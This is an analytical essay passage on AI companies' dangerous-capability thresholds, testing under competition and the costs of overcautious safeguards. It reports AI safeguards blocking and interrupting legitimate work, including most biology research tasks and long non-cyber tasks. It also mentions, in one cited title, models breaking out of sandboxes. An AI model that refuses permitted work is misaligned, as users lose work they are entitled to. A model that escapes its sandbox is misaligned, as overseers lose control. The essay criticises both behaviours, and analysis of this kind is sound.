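Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that saves a moderately resourced team a lot of time without equalling a leading specialist might have met the old wording and would not meet the new one. Moving a threshold can be reasonable when the old one was vague, but the company should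 report its verdict under both wordings.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of capability testing, identifies two ways in which competition between laboratories can undermine testing. Companies may never build up the resources for good tests, or they may have good tests but be unable to act on the results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that OpenAI restricted its most capable cyber model to vetted security teams because of the risk, then put models with comparable capabilities on general sale two weeks later. Better safeguards could justify such a change, but the short interval raises the suspicion that competitors influenced it.

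The companies have also published findings that cost them money. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. But a Critical rating also makes a model look powerful, so announcing one doesn't prove that a company would be as frank about a less flattering result.

### The costs of overcaution

Safeguards against a capability inconvenience a model's users even when the model lacks that capability. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag and interrupt legitimate activity, including long tasks and work unrelated to cybersecurity. Some users can review the flagged action and continue, but when software connects to Astra directly, the task stops.

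Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer blocks in biology and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks added little or no safety.

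Overcaution can also make people less safe. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic on the security of its Firefox browser, and Help Net Security quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's vulnerability discovery metrics. A defender who can't get access to the model will take longer to fix some of the flaws it can find.

Companies can reduce these losses without dropping the precaution. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, Anthropic answers with an older model instead of refusing, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Both measures reduce the loss from failing to recognise that a capability is absent. This raises the loss ratio, so it is reasonable to require stronger evidence before declaring a capability absent.

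Warnings also become less informative if companies issue them for nearly every model. Suppose a company issues a "cannot rule out" warning for every dangerous model and 90% of harmless ones. If 10% of models are dangerous, a model with the warning has only an 11% chance of being dangerous. Users may stop taking the warnings seriously, and staff may treat the safeguards as routine.

CB-1 is an example of how a precaution can become permanent. In May 2025 Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the extra protections. In September 2026, after several more generations of models, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 had passed a similar threshold, and continued to treat its models as though they had. Keeping the safeguards was probably right, because the models had become more capable. But by then readers could learn almost nothing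 from the phrase "conservatively treated" about how likely the capability was. A company that acts before it has settled the question could avoid this by publishing a probability and a date by which it will decide.
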